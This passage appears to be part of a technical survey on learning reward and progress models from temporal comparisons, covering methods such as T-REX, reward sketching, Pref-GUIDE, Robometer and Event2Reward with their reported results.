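The closest parallel in language models is the method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). It scores a chatbot's answer after every token, so that the changes in score add up to the score of the finished answer. The method trains on choices between finished answers, with no marks inside them, and adds two squared penalties. One keeps neighbouring scores close together, much like the penalty on unmarked pairs, and the other keeps each score close to the final one.

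Nikulkov tested whether the penalties made the scores of unfinished answers more reliable by measuring how often the models picked the better of two answers when given only the first half of each. For a model with 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on finished answers hardly changed. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on the first halves rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%. In one example, the score fell sharply when an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8.

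Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, turned feedback on a single run into pairs without using progress marks. They used ratings that 50 people gave continuously while watching agents learn three games. They compared only clips from the same five-second window. Each window held ten clips, which gave 45 pairs, and they counted clips as tied if their ratings differed by less than 5% of the range.

Ji and Chen chose short windows because they suspected that people become stricter as an agent improves, and reward exploration early on but penalise it later. They found that similar clips often had very different ratings, which fits this explanation but could also be noise. When the ratings were of good quality, rewards learned from the pairs worked better than rewards fitted directly to the ratings. Ji and Chen score each clip separately, whereas the Interactive Agents Team's utility depends on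 the whole episode so far.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares moments within an episode based on when a person steps in to correct a robot. The data contain 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person intervened, so each moment is worth less than the one before. Another assumes that the behaviour first improved and then got worse. The method converts differences in value into probabilities with Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one. The paper doesn't cite the Interactive Agents Team.

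Wang and Fitzgerald also compared training on neighbouring moments with training on all pairs of moments. When they assumed steady decline, the learned values predicted the time until a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds with training on neighbouring moments and 1.14 seconds with training on all pairs. Training on neighbouring moments also tended to work better for inferring the goal the person wanted the robot to reach, though not with every type of model.

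This raises the question of whether the Interactive Agents Team's algorithm should use distant pairs as well as neighbouring ones. In the example with six times, neighbouring pairs alone would give one push up, one push down and three penalties, with no pairs dropped. But the result may not apply to the team's algorithm, because its distant pairs have a human mark between them, while Wang and Fitzgerald's rest on an assumption about the whole period before the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald also tested only these predictions and didn't train a robot on the learned values.

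## Can the order of time replace human marks?

The Interactive Agents Team needed five million human marks to learn which moments of an episode were better than others. If an agent usually gets closer to its goal as time passes, a system can instead use the order of the moments, treating later ones as better than earlier ones without human marks.

### Worse runs and earlier runs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. The method starts with a few complete runs, ranked from worst to best. It cuts a snippet from each of two runs, assumes that the snippet from the better run is better, and fits a reward for each state with the usual segment loss. Ranking twelve runs takes at most 66 comparisons, but the runs provide thousands of pairs of snippets.

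Many of these labels are wrong. Suppose one cup robot walks straight to the table, and another moves slowly and only reaches square 4. A snippet of the first robot on squares 1 and 2 counts as better than a snippet of the second on squares 3 and 4. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues avoided such pairs by requiring the snippet from the better run to start no earlier than the other snippet. This improved the results and also encourages rewards that rise as a game goes on.

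The demonstrations came from copies of a program saved at regular intervals as it learned to play from the true score. Agents trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the trained agent averaged 221. In Hero, the agent scored nothing. In Q\*bert, the agent scored over 32,000 by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, although the learned reward was a poor predictor of the quality of play better than the demonstrations.

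When people compared pairs of videos of the same demonstrations, the majority choice matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Agents still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

For three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues then removed the ranking and assumed that each run was better than the learner's earlier runs. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

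| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Trained on true ranking | Trained on order in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| Hopper, worst 9 runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Ant, worst 12 runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 runs | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking by time often worked about as well as the true ranking. Both failed in the last row, so the time-based labels can't be the only cause of that failure. But the learner improved over time because it was training on the true reward. Without that reward, the method needs another learner that is already improving, such as a person practising a skill.

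### Drawing progress as a curve

A ranking of runs does not directly show what happened within each one. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve of a robot's progress as they moved through a video of it. The curve could fall when the robot undid its work. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

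People largely agreed about which moments of an episode were better, but used different scales. The researchers therefore compared only frames from the same episode. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame q than at frame t, the loss for that pair is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

Suppose one person draws frames t and q at 0.3 and 0.6, and another draws them at 0.1 and 0.9. If the model predicts 0.50 for t and 0.52 for q, the loss is 0.08 for both people. It falls to zero once the predicted gap reaches 0.1, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss would keep pushing the predictions apart. A second loss ties the scale to success by penalizing predicted rewards below 0.9 for frames that people drew in the "task achieved" zone at the top, and above 0.7 for all other frames.

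People sketched between 585 and 1,201 episodes per task, and researchers then used the learned reward to label about 190 hours of recordings. A robot arm trained on those recordings lifted a block in 80% of trials, stacked one block on another in 60% and lifted a cloth in 74%. Early versions of the reward gave high values to some unwanted behaviour, so annotators sketched episodes that showed it and the researchers retrained the reward model, usually two or three times per task.

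Sketching requires people to compare two moments reliably. Cabi and colleagues note that this is hard for walking, which repeats the same movements, and for tasks where the right speed varies.

### Ratings within five seconds

A person can also rate an agent live. Ji and Chen compare ratings within five-second windows to allow for shifts in the viewer's standards. Suppose a viewer of a treasure hunt rates exploring at 0.6 and heading for the treasure at 0.9 in the first minute, but 0.1 and 0.4 in the eighth. A model fitted to the raw ratings learns that exploring early was better than heading for the treasure later. Comparing ratings within each window ranks heading for the treasure higher both times.

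The window moves forward one clip at a time, so the same pair can appear in several windows. Ten minutes of ratings at two per second give about 54,000 training pairs, but only about 10,800 of them are distinct. Neighbouring clips appear together in nine windows, while clips 4.5 seconds apart appear together in only one. Training therefore gives most weight to pairs of clips that are close together. This leaves little time for the viewer's standard to change between clips, but also little time for the agent's behaviour to change.

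Removing either the windows or the allowance for ties made the agents perform worse. The method still depends on careful raters. With the 15 raters who scored highest on cognitive tests, it did better than fitting the ratings directly in all three games, but with all 50 raters it did slightly worse in the treasure hunt.

As a remedy, Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model for each person and had all 50 models vote on every pair, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip. If 30 models score the first clip higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 score them equally, the label is 35/50, or 0.7. Agents trained on these labels did best with both groups of raters, and in two games they also beat agents trained on expert-designed rewards. In bowling, the simplest game, pooling everyone's comparisons in one model worked better than voting.

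### Elapsed time as the label

Many robot researchers now use elapsed time to label their large collections of successful demonstrations. If a demonstration has T frames, frame t gets a progress label of t/T, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. Every frame then counts as better than all the frames before it. The Interactive Agents Team's penalty on unmarked pairs discourages a model from scoring frames by elapsed time in this way.

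For example, suppose a robot takes ten seconds to put a cup into a closed cupboard.

| Seconds | What happens | Label at the end | Real progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Picks up the cup | 0.2 | Rises |
| 2–3 | Pauses | 0.3 | Stays the same |
| 3–4 | Drops the cup back onto the table | 0.4 | Falls |
| 4–6 | Picks it up again | 0.6 | Recovers |
| 6–7 | Puts it down to free the gripper | 0.7 | Rises |
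| 7–8 | Opens the cupboard | 0.8 | Rises |
| 8–10 | Picks up the cup and puts it inside | 1.0 | Rises |

After the drop, the cup is back on the table with a label of 0.4, twice its label in the gripper at two seconds. An agent rewarded for rising labels would gain by dropping the cup. If the robot had first gone to the wrong cupboard, the labels would have risen during the detour too. And if the attempt had ended in failure at four seconds, dividing the elapsed time by the attempt's length would have given the dropped cup a label of 1.

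At six seconds the robot puts the cup down, which looks much like dropping it. The label correctly rises here, because the robot needs its gripper free to open the door. A simple rule that progress falls whenever the cup leaves the gripper would therefore introduce a new error.

### Reversed video and failed attempts

One remedy is to create setbacks from successful recordings. *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a demonstration backwards. If the video runs until the robot grasps a cup and then rewinds, the robot seems to drop it, and the model trains on labels that fall during the reversed part. *RoboReward* (2026) pairs videos with instructions that the robot didn't carry out, and cuts successful episodes short so that they show only partial progress.

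These edits need no new recordings, but they can't show a failure that doesn't appear in the originals, such as a broken cup. Reversed video can also show physically impossible events, such as spilled water flowing back into a glass. A reversed pick-up resembles a deliberate put-down, so it may teach a model to penalise the step at six seconds unless the model accounts for the instruction and the earlier events.

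*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds real failures to the training data. Its dataset has over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. The model learns t/T labels from successful demonstrations, and it also predicts which of two videos carries out the instruction better. The researchers generated these pairs automatically by matching a success with a failure, a correct video with one of a different task, or a normal video with a rewound one. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell which is better.

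The comparison part isn't a Bradley–Terry model, because the network gives one output for the pair instead of a score for each video. The agent's reward comes from the progress predictions, which improve because both parts share a network. The table shows results on recordings from places that weren't in the training data.

| Training | Correlation with elapsed time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
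| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The middle column uses only successful videos, so a reward that simply increased with time would score a perfect 1. The last column shows how well the final reward ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts, from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). Time labels alone did well in the middle column but poorly in the last, which matters more for training an agent.

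On a real robot arm, training with these rewards raised a policy's success on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Rewards from the *RoboReward* model raised it only to 55%, partly because that model often gave the highest reward for moving the wrong object. Liang and colleagues warn that their own model may miss rare failures and failures that depend on things a camera can't detect, such as a weak grip.

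### Marking only the setbacks

Comparing two whole attempts doesn't show when the worse one went wrong. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines time labels with comparisons within an episode. It uses the time label t/T, the fraction of the recording elapsed, only for successful recordings without stalls or setbacks. In the others, annotators mark where progress stalled, fell or recovered, but not by how much.

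If the robot drops a cup and later recovers it, the model should predict less progress after the drop than both before it and after the recovery. With p_before, p_drop and p_after for these predictions and m for a required margin, the loss is

max(0, p_drop − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

If the predictions are 0.50 before the drop, 0.60 after it and 0.55 after the recovery, a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.2², or 0.04. The loss reaches zero when the prediction after the drop falls to 0.40. Training on this loss treats the other two predictions as fixed.

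The agent's reward is the task's reward for success plus γp_(t+1) − p_t, where p_t is the predicted progress at time t. This is potential-based shaping, so in principle a wrong prediction can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

Nie and colleagues tested the comparisons on four simulated tasks, using the same type of network throughout. The table shows the agents' success rate averaged over training.

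| Labels used to train the reward model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Time only | 19.6% |
| Time and comparisons of whole attempts | 19.4% |
| Time and comparisons within an attempt | 36.7% |

Comparisons within an attempt didn't work on their own. A model whose later training used only these gave nearly the same prediction throughout an episode, with a range of 0.002, because such comparisons don't fix the scale of the predictions. On 46 new recordings in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it, even the combined model satisfied only 54% of the expected relations, compared with 42% for time labels alone.

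The rewards still helped on real robots. After 30 minutes of training, success on three insertion tasks averaged 60%, compared with 38% for Liang and colleagues' model and 23% for agents rewarded only for success. On three easier tasks, the averages were 90%, 82% and 67%.

This method reduces the need for human marks but does not remove it. People and the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol independently annotated the recordings used for the general reward model, and they agreed on the main type of event in 88% of one set of 8,146 recordings. Adapting the reward model to a new task then took about a minute of human annotation on five imperfect recordings.

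Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, turn marked errors into numerical labels instead. They give each stage of a task a fixed share of the progress, so fast and slow demonstrations get the same label at the end of a stage. Within a stage, progress rises steadily until an error begins, then falls at up to the same rate until the error ends. If progress has reached 0.4 and was rising by 0.01 per frame, an error that lasts 20 frames can lower it to 0.2. The fall therefore depends on how long the error lasts, and a long fumble can lower progress more than a brief error that ruins the task, such as dropping an object.

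The two teams also disagree about what counts as a setback. When a robot closes its gripper on empty air, Wang and colleagues mark an error and lower the progress label, but Nie and colleagues count this as lost progress only if the robot was already holding the object.
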